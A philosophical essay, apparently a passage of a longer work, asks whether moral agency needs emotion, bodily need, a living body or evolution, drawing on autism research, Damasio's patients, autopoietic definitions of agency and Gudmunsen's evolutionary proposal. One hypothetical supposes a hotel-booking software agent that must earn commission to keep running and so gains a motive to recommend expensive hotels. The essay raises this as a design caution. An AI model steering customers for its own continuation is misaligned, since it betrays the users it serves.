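In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people, two groups that psychologists had described as lacking empathy. Many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing, whereas psychopaths typically don't, so a lack of empathy can't by itself explain why psychopaths are indifferent to morality. Kennett argued that a moral agent has to be moved by the thought that something is a reason. For example, an autistic woman who doesn't notice from a colleague's face that her joke has upset him may apologise as soon as he tells her, while a psychopath may notice immediately and make the joke again.

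However, "empathy" can mean either working out what other people feel or being moved by it. Autistic people often find the first difficult, but many are deeply affected by other people's distress once they recognise it. In 1996 Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventions, even when they failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs. Kennett's comparison is therefore good evidence that a moral agent needn't be skilled at reading other people, but weaker evidence that it needn't feel anything for them. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued that the concern for rules and order common among autistic people has its own emotional basis.

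None of these studies included anyone without emotions. Psychopaths get angry and bored, and they enjoy things. Studies of people can show that an agent doesn't need a particular emotion, but they can hardly show that it doesn't need any.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who came a little closer to this. Damage to the front of the brain had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact. When Damasio offered one of them two dates for his next appointment, the man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. He stopped only when Damasio told him to come on the second date, which he accepted at once.

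This suggests that emotions help people to stop deliberating and decide. The patient could give plenty of reasons, but he lacked the sense that half an hour was too long to spend on the choice. An agent needs some way to stop deliberating, since it would otherwise never act. But a machine could use a time limit, or a rule to pick either option when the reasons are nearly equal.

### Does an agent have to need anything?

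In *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, Danaher (2019) reads Amanda Sharkey as arguing that moral agency depends on emotions such as empathy, shame and resentment, and as assuming that emotions require a biological body. Even if moral agency does depend on emotions, the assumption about bodies needs its own argument.

One such argument starts from need. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out in the 1960s that a living thing must keep taking in matter and energy to survive, whereas a stone lasts unless something destroys it. In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used this idea to define an agent as a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings and acts on them according to norms that come from its need to maintain itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this definition. The sugar is good for the bacterium whether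 or not anybody is watching, whereas a room's temperature matters to the householder but not to the thermostat.

*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* argues that full autonomy requires a motivational component, so that the agent can appraise events in relation to itself. A rabbit that fears a noise, for example, is registering danger to itself. On this view, emotions are how a being with needs tracks how things are going for it. The paper contrasts this with Arkin's design for military robots, which it does not regard as fully autonomous.

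This view explains why a robot should mind about rust, which Hooker's account leaves out even though it lets the household robot cite its rusty joints as a reason. If the robot felt nothing and its maker would replace the joints, rust might matter only to the owner who wants clean dishes. Even so, the robot could have a reason to avoid rust, because it couldn't do its work with seized joints. People have many reasons of this kind. A courier maintains her van because she needs it to deliver parcels, not for the van's own sake.

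Not all human reasons come from self-maintenance, though someone could object that the courier delivers parcels only because she has to eat. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger makes his own body worse off, and a hunger striker acts against his most urgent need. Defenders of the objection can say that only a creature with needs could have come to care about a stranger or a cause. That may be how people came to care about them, but the donor's reason is that the stranger is ill.

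Suppose two software agents that book hotels have identical abilities, but one runs on an account that its owner tops up, while the other has to earn commission to pay for its computing time and shuts down if it runs out of money. A customer uses a wheelchair, so both agents reject a hotel with steps at the entrance. It would be odd to say that only the agent that might run out of money rejected the hotel for a reason. Its need gives it additional reasons, such as earning money, but the steps are a reason to reject the hotel whether or not the agent has that need. The need also gives the agent a motive to recommend expensive hotels, so a company should think carefully before building needs into its software to make it more like an agent.

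The bacterium has needs and maintains itself, but it can't consider whether to swim towards the sugar. Need may be enough for agency in Barandiaran and colleagues' broad sense, but it isn't enough for acting on reasons. The hotel agents suggest that acting on reasons doesn't require need either.

### What kind of body?

An agent has to be able to affect something and find out what happened. If "having a body" means only this, agency probably requires a body. Gudmunsen defines an agent as an embodied system that interacts systematically with its environment, but he counts a program that controls a digital body in a simulated world as embodied in a weaker sense. A language-model agent that edits files and reads the error messages would probably qualify as well.

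After a stroke in 1995 left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, he dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. His case shows that an agent can act with very little bodily movement. It doesn't show that an agent can exist without being alive, since Bauby still had a living body that could suffer and die. Nor does it show that life is necessary, which would require a further argument, such as the argument from need.

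### Could moral agency have to evolve?

Gudmunsen thinks designing an agent usually undermines its autonomy, so he proposes letting artificial moral agents evolve. Researchers in artificial life already run simulations in which programs compete, reproduce with random changes, and pass on whatever helps them survive. They usually do this to study evolution.

Gudmunsen hopes artificial organisms could acquire moral capacities in the same order as our ancestors did. Biological capacities came first, such as the dispositions that make bees cooperate. Psychological capacities followed, such as a chimpanzee's emotions and its ability to guess what others want. Humans then added concepts, which allow them to respond to moral reasons much more precisely. He thinks artificial organisms have a high chance of reaching roughly the chimpanzee's level, and a lower but significant chance of responding to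 moral reasons well enough to be moral agents. Concepts are the hardest step, because conceptual language has evolved only once on Earth. If designers supplied the concepts themselves, they might undermine the autonomy that evolution was supposed to provide.

One reply is that this explains how human agency arose without explaining what agency is. Aeroplanes can fly without the feathers that birds evolved. Gudmunsen accepts much of this reply. He says that human capacities are sufficient for responding adequately to moral reasons, but that he hasn't shown they are necessary. He prefers evolution mainly because of his view about designers, and if we reject that view, evolution is only one possible way to produce a moral agent.

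Language models suggest that capacities needn't develop in the order they did in humans. They learned to use concepts from human writing, without first acquiring a bee's dispositions or a chimpanzee's emotions. We may doubt how well they understand these concepts, but we should judge their understanding by what they can do with them.

Gudmunsen also does not want machines to resemble us too closely. He thinks all human theories share the biases of human nature, and that artificial moral agents could help us correct those biases by offering a different point of view. A machine that copied our emotions and needs in every detail would be less useful for this.

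### Parts of agency and the human way of having them

The comparison with flying works only if we know what flying is. Schönecker warns that saying a computer feels is like saying a planet flies just because it moves through space. Similarly, we can't call a human trait inessential until we know what it does for an agent and whether anything else could do the same.

| What an agent must be able to do | What helps humans do it | What might do it in a machine |
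|---|---|---|
| Treat some outcomes as better than others | Desires, pleasure and pain | Goals that stay stable when the wording changes |
| Notice a relevant fact that nobody has pointed out | Fear, sympathy and curiosity | Monitoring and searching for relevant facts |
| Stop deliberating and decide | A feeling that one option is good enough | A time limit or a rule for close decisions |
| Affect its surroundings and learn the result | Limbs and senses | Tools, sensors and error messages |

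The abilities in the first column are arguably parts of agency. For example, if a system treated no outcome as better than any other, nothing could count for or against what it did, so it would have no reasons. Something like motivation is therefore necessary, even if feelings aren't. This narrows Hooker and Kim's claim a little. A machine can be an agent without intellectual curiosity, but it must have some way to discover facts that bear on its decisions, as people often do through curiosity.

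Sympathy, hunger, flesh and an evolutionary history seem to be features of human agency rather than requirements for agency in general. Sympathy has the strongest claim to be a requirement, because a being without experience might not fully understand suffering, but that doubt concerns only moral agency.

Someone judging a care robot should therefore give little weight to whether it says it feels sorry for a patient in pain. She should check whether it notices when a patient is too weak to call for help, and whether it interrupts its round to fetch a nurse. She could also have a patient groan while rehearsing a play, with the script open on the bed, and see whether the robot can distinguish this from real pain.
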